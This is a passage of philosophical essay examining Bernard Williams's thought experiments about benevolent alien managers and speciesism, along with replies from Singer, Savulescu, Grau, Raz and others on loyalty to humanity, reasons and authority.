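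Williams asks what it would be like to feel every creature's pain at once, as vividly as one's own. He thinks it would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who grasped it even for a moment and acted on it would annihilate the planet. In his view, our inability to care equally about all suffering is a condition of staying sane. We have good reasons to extend our sympathy to more people and to other animals, but those reasons come from within human life, where compassion is already one of our dispositions.

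Singer and the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu reply that Williams's observer notices only suffering. Singer has never held that we should only minimise suffering, and an observer who also took on every creature's happiness might want the world to continue. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answers that an observer who was anything like a decent person might still find the suffering too much to bear, whatever joy came with it. He compares the observer to Alyosha in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who says he would not make everyone happy for ever if it required torturing one small child to death.

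This argument is a good reason not to treat the observer's feelings as a guide to action, but it doesn't show that some suffering matters less. A surgeon who felt every incision couldn't operate, yet each patient's pain matters as much as any other's. Utilitarians can keep this claim about pain without appealing to the observer. The argument does count against one reason for trusting superior beings, since a being that could feel far more of the world's suffering than we can might be a worse judge of what to do about it.

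### The benevolent managers

Williams then imagines creatures from space who can argue with us. Robert Nozick had used similar visitors to argue for vegetarianism, reasoning that if humans may eat less intelligent animals, much more intelligent visitors may eat humans. Williams replies that meat-eaters may care about how much animals understand, not how much less they understand than we do. He adds that if the visitors proposed to eat us, it would be crazy to debate their rights. He quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said of an attacking tiger, "I defend against him not my right, but myself."

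Williams makes his aliens benevolent and fair-minded because hostile aliens would make the question too easy. They have run peaceful societies for much longer than we have, and have learned that too much cultural independence, or attachment to one's own species, leads to instability and injustice. They therefore propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Humans divide into collaborators, who accept the proposal on principle, and resisters, who organise under slogans such as "Defend humanity".

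The collaborators needn't be cowards, since they may share moral principles with the aliens, as they would if the true principles hold for all rational beings. Those principles might imply only that the two species should leave each other alone. But if they have to live together and human prejudices do cause injustice, Williams accepts that the shared principles could require humans to give up their prejudices.

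Williams then imagines that the aliens might conclude that human prejudices are beyond reform, and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. He doesn't say that the collaborators would have to agree, but he can't see how they could be sure that any reluctance they felt wasn't another self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left at this point is "Which side are you on?"

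The story shows that "stand up for human beings" makes sense as an ethical appeal. The resisters are loyal to their species, much as Basque separatists are loyal to the Basques. Williams thinks we already rely on this loyalty whenever we give someone special consideration because they are human. We seldom notice, he thinks, only because no other species on Earth can appeal to a loyalty of its own. He accepts that people can argue about the merits of any group loyalty, so the story doesn't show that loyalty to humanity outweighs everything else, or that the aliens have made a mistake. It does suggest that people who want to justify everything human from outside the human point of view may end up with no reason to object to humanity's removal.

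### The parallel with racism

Williams tries to distinguish loyalty to humanity from racism by how people defend them. Racists who have to justify themselves seldom think it enough to say that someone is black. They add falsehoods about intelligence or character. But when we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without wanting to know anything more about them.

In a 2009 essay subtitled "What Do We Owe the Gods?", Savulescu points out that this difference is accidental. A racist could treat race as a basic reason and offer no rationalisation, and a defender of humanity could invent one, such as the claim that only humans have souls. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and that Williams admitted the difference didn't prove that favouring humans was no prejudice. That is a fair reading of Williams, but it doesn't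 answer Savulescu's objection, because a racist who gave up the falsehoods and kept the preference would be more honest but no better.

Savulescu also calls species membership arbitrary, since it depends on chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. If we discovered that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon, we probably wouldn't mind much, and he concludes that species doesn't matter to us. Grau thinks this shows only that the *biological* classification doesn't matter. People had the idea of a human being long before they had genetics, and our silicon neighbours would fall under it. This is persuasive, though it makes the boundary of humanity less definite. If silicon neighbours can be human in this sense because we have shared our lives with them, then perhaps some of the newcomers' descendants could be too, after a few centuries among us.

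To show what this everyday idea does, the American philosopher Cora Diamond points out in *Eating Meat and Eating People* (1978) that we don't eat our dead. A corpse can't suffer or reason, so its capacities can't explain why the suggestion would horrify people. Diamond thinks that not eating our dead is part of how we understand what a human being is, and that people who reduce ethics to a list of capacities overlook this. She isn't excusing the way people treat animals, which also troubles her. McMahan replies that a better theory might lead us to revise such practices.

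Diamond's example shows that we don't care only about capacities, but not that anyone else has to care as we do. The newcomers might see nothing wrong with composting their own dead. Other philosophers have tried to turn what we care about into a justification. Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'*, defends Williams against Savulescu and concludes that nothing is obviously wrong with being a speciesist. Kieran Setiya argues in *Humanism* (2019) that humans have reason to care about one another that they don't have to care about other animals, and that this view respects the equal worth of people born with severe cognitive disabilities.

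### Reasons that don't depend on what we want

These disputes rest on a disagreement about reasons. Williams held that people have a reason to do something only if they could reach it by sound deliberation from what already motivates them. Their motivations include loyalties, long-term projects and emotional responses as well as desires. For example, a man who hates exercise may have a reason to exercise because he wants to see his grandchildren grow up. If nothing he cared about could lead him to exercise, Williams would say he had no reason to, however good it would be for him.

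Savulescu thinks that some reasons don't depend on motivation. He thinks the badness of pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it. He objects that on a view like Williams's, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care about them. In Walker's interview *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, Singer places Kant, Henry Sidgwick and Derek Parfit on this side, and Hume, Mackie and A. J. Ayer on the other.

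Grau replies that Savulescu's description is a caricature, because uncaring parents might still come to care through reflection and imagination. He adds that even if some reasons are independent of our motives, one of them could be a reason for humans to care about humanity. The first reply doesn't cover parents whom no reflection would move, and Williams has to accept that they have no reason to care. The second reply is better, because believing that such reasons exist doesn't settle what they are.

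If the aliens are right, then on Savulescu's view their verdict could give every human a strong reason to accept it without resisting, even if no human could be moved by that reason. On Williams's view, it gives a reason only to people who could reach that conclusion by reasoning from what they care about. A devoted utilitarian might be one, but a farmer who wants to leave her land to her children probably isn't.

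Savulescu nevertheless thinks people may fight back. He says that self-interest is a source of reasons separate from morality, so a person might have most reason to desert even when morality requires their death. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams asked whether the resisters could be *morally* justified. Grau is right, but Savulescu's argument also shows that someone can believe in reasons independent of our motives without thinking that moral reasons always outweigh the others.

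Singer gives a more direct answer to the question of which side he is on: "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could ever find that removing humanity was the only way to avoid much greater misery. But if that really were the only way, he would reject the instinct to stand by his own species.

### What loyalty can justify

People could also use Williams's question to rally support for a bad cause. In 1861 many white Southerners believed that a stronger power, convinced of its moral superiority, was about to destroy their way of life. They could ask their neighbours, "Which side are you on?" Their attachment to their homes and families was real, but it couldn't justify keeping other people enslaved. Williams knew that group loyalty often brings lies and violence, but his essay offers no test for when such loyalty is acceptable.

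One possible test of loyalty is whether it comes from a valuable relationship. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, describe a choice between rescuing two strangers drowning on one side of a pier and one person drowning on the other. It seems permissible to save the one because he is your brother, but not because he is the same race as you. Brothers usually have a relationship worth valuing for its own sake, while sharing a race doesn't create one. The philosopher John Cottingham proposes instead that partiality is justified when human flourishing needs it, as it needs families but not racism. Pugh and colleagues object that this would permit racism wherever it helped people flourish.

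They tentatively suggest that humans have something of value in common, the history in which they developed their language, culture and reasoning. To see how much this could justify, they vary Williams's burning building:

| In one room | In the other | Whom you may save |
|---|---|---|
| A permanently unconscious human | A benevolent alien who is a person | You must save the alien |
| A human who is a person | A benevolent alien who is a person | Plausibly, you may choose the human |

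On this account, loyalty to humanity can decide between beings with equally strong claims, but it ranks below the duties we owe to every person. It would support resisting aliens who wanted to erase human cultures to make administration slightly smoother, but it couldn't outweigh the lives of billions of other persons if those lives really depended on our removal.

This limit also keeps loyalty from justifying whatever a group wants. The newcomers may be loyal too, and may rescue their own kind first from a burning building, but they may not set fire to it with humans inside. The same rule would have allowed white Southerners to help their own families first, but not to enslave other people.

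However, the rule works only if outsiders have claims that don't depend on anyone's loyalty. If the newcomers are right that humans have no moral status, they have no duty to leave humans unharmed, and humans can't use loyalty to argue otherwise. Loyalty can still give humans a reason to stand by one another, so it is a better argument for resistance when addressed to other humans, including the collaborators, than when addressed to the newcomers.

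Pugh and colleagues also discuss the philosopher G. A. Cohen's argument for preserving humanity, which rests partly on value and only partly on loyalty. Suppose builders could put up a finer Great Pyramid, but only by demolishing the old one. Cohen thinks the existing pyramid's value gives us a reason to refuse, even though the new one would be better. He thinks the same of other valuable things, including humans with all their flaws, and adds that we have a further reason to preserve humans because "they are us". He accepts that a large enough gain could outweigh both reasons. But if he is right about the first, anyone of any species who proposed to replace humans with slightly better beings would be overlooking a reason not to.

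### Expertise and authority

The newcomers might order humans to give up their lives without first persuading them. An expert can tell people what they have reason to do, but an authority can give them a duty to do something by ordering it. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher whose work on political authority inspired Zagzebski's account of belief, asked how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz (2006) defends an answer he had given many years earlier, the "service conception".

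On this conception, authorities serve people by helping them to act on reasons they already have. *The Service Conception* sets out two of the conditions:

- **Normal justification:** a person would conform better to the reasons that apply to her anyway by trying to follow the authority's directives than by not doing so.
- **Independence:** on the matter in question, it is better for her to conform to those reasons than to decide for herself.

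Suppose a captain is entering an unfamiliar harbour with a local pilot's help. She already has every reason to avoid the rocks, and the pilot knows where they are, so when he tells her to turn, she does best to turn at once without working it out herself. As Raz says in a passage quoted in Himma's *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right to Tell Me What to Do*, the decision is meant to "replace the reasons on which it depends". But if the pilot told her to sink the ship so that his brother could collect the insurance, the order wouldn't bind her, however well he knew the harbour, because obeying it wouldn't help her act on any reason she had.

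An order to die so that the newcomers can have our land looks like the pilot's second order. On Raz's account, it could bind humans only if they already had sufficient reason to die for this purpose. The newcomers' intelligence might help humans recognise such a reason, but couldn't create one. Humans who share Savulescu's view of reasons could believe that morality supplies one, but those who share Williams's view would have to find it in what they care about, and most would not.

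The independence condition raises a further difficulty, because making some decisions for oneself may be more important than making them correctly. A computer might choose a better husband for Leila than she would, but many people think it more important that she choose for herself. Giving up one's life seems at least as personal a decision. But nobody thinks a murderer should be left to decide for himself whether to kill. Likewise, if humans' refusal to die would doom millions of others, it might be more important for them to do the right thing than to make up their own minds.

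Some critics, including Himma, think that Raz's account grants authority too easily. A nutritionist may know far better than Ben what he should eat, and he would be healthier if he obeyed her, but she can't oblige him to follow her advice. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis also fails to explain when a democratic government is legitimate. Citizens usually want a say in the laws as well as good laws, and the newcomers have offered humans no vote. Robert Paul Wolff went further and claimed that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. Gur (2024) compares Wolff's position with Raz's in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*. If any of these critics is right, the newcomers would need more than good judgement to have authority over us.

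### A wiser God's command

Religious thinkers have long faced the same question about God, whether his commands would bind people simply because they were his. Believers usually describe him as all-knowing, perfectly good and the creator of the people he commands, which gives him much better credentials than other superior beings would have.

The American philosopher James Rachels thought that no being could have such a claim on us. Rachels, in *God and Moral Autonomy*, starts from the idea that God, if he exists, is worthy of worship. Logical Atheist's *There Cannot Be Any Being Who Is God* (2020) reproduces the argument from one of his essays, which in outline runs:

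1. Any being who is God must deserve worship.
2. Worship means giving up one's role as an autonomous moral agent, so no being could deserve it.
3. So no being is God.

The second step relies on the claim that worshippers put obedience to God above everything, whereas a moral agent's first commitment is to do what she herself thinks right. Coulter, a philosopher at Gettysburg College, says people have used the same idea against divine command theories of ethics. If humans are autonomous, no one can have a duty to do something merely because God or anyone else commands it.

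Quinn argues in *Religious Obedience and Moral Autonomy* that Rachels's argument is unsound. One natural reply to the argument is that a person can use her own judgement in deciding to obey. If she has good reason to believe that God is perfectly good and never mistaken, she will do right by always obeying him, and she can see this without abandoning her moral agency. That seems correct, but her obedience then depends on her confidence that the command is God's and that God is good. Kant thought that when a voice told Abraham to kill his son, Abraham should have answered that he was certain he ought not to kill a good son but was not certain that the voice was God's.

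In *An Essay on Divine Authority* (2002), the philosopher Mark Murphy argues that God's perfections don't entail that all rational creatures are already under his authority, though he thinks they have strong reason to place themselves under it. A perfectly good being would give excellent advice, but that wouldn't give it a right to obedience. If Murphy is right about God, the superior beings have a much weaker claim to authority, because they aren't perfect, they didn't create us, and we have no comparable reason to put ourselves under their authority.

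### Where Agar and Williams part

Agar holds that if post-persons sacrificed ordinary persons only when morality allowed it, the ordinary persons would have no moral complaint, because nobody would have treated them unjustly. They would still lose a great deal, which is partly why he opposes creating post-persons. In Williams's example, the humans who resist the aliens first ask whether to stand by their own kind, not whether the aliens' verdict is morally correct.

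Agar and Williams disagree about whether a moral verdict that doesn't depend on the human point of view can settle what humans have reason to accept. Agar assumes that it can, relying on Michael Smith's theory, on which a correct verdict gives the victims the same reasons as everyone else. Williams denies that anything outside human life has this authority over it. The two could still agree about how clever and benevolent the superior beings are, and even that shared principles favour those beings.

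People can reject Agar's conclusion without following Williams. They can accept the premise and still deny that a justified sacrifice leaves its victims with no complaint. Even a justified killing leaves reason for regret, and perhaps for apology or compensation to the survivors. It is also unclear whether a right to sacrifice someone gives the victim a duty to allow it. Suppose a pilot is about to bomb a weapons factory to end a terrible war, knowing that the blast will kill people in the next street. Some philosophers think those people must let the plane pass if the bombing is justified. Others think they may shoot it down if they have no other way to save themselves and their children.
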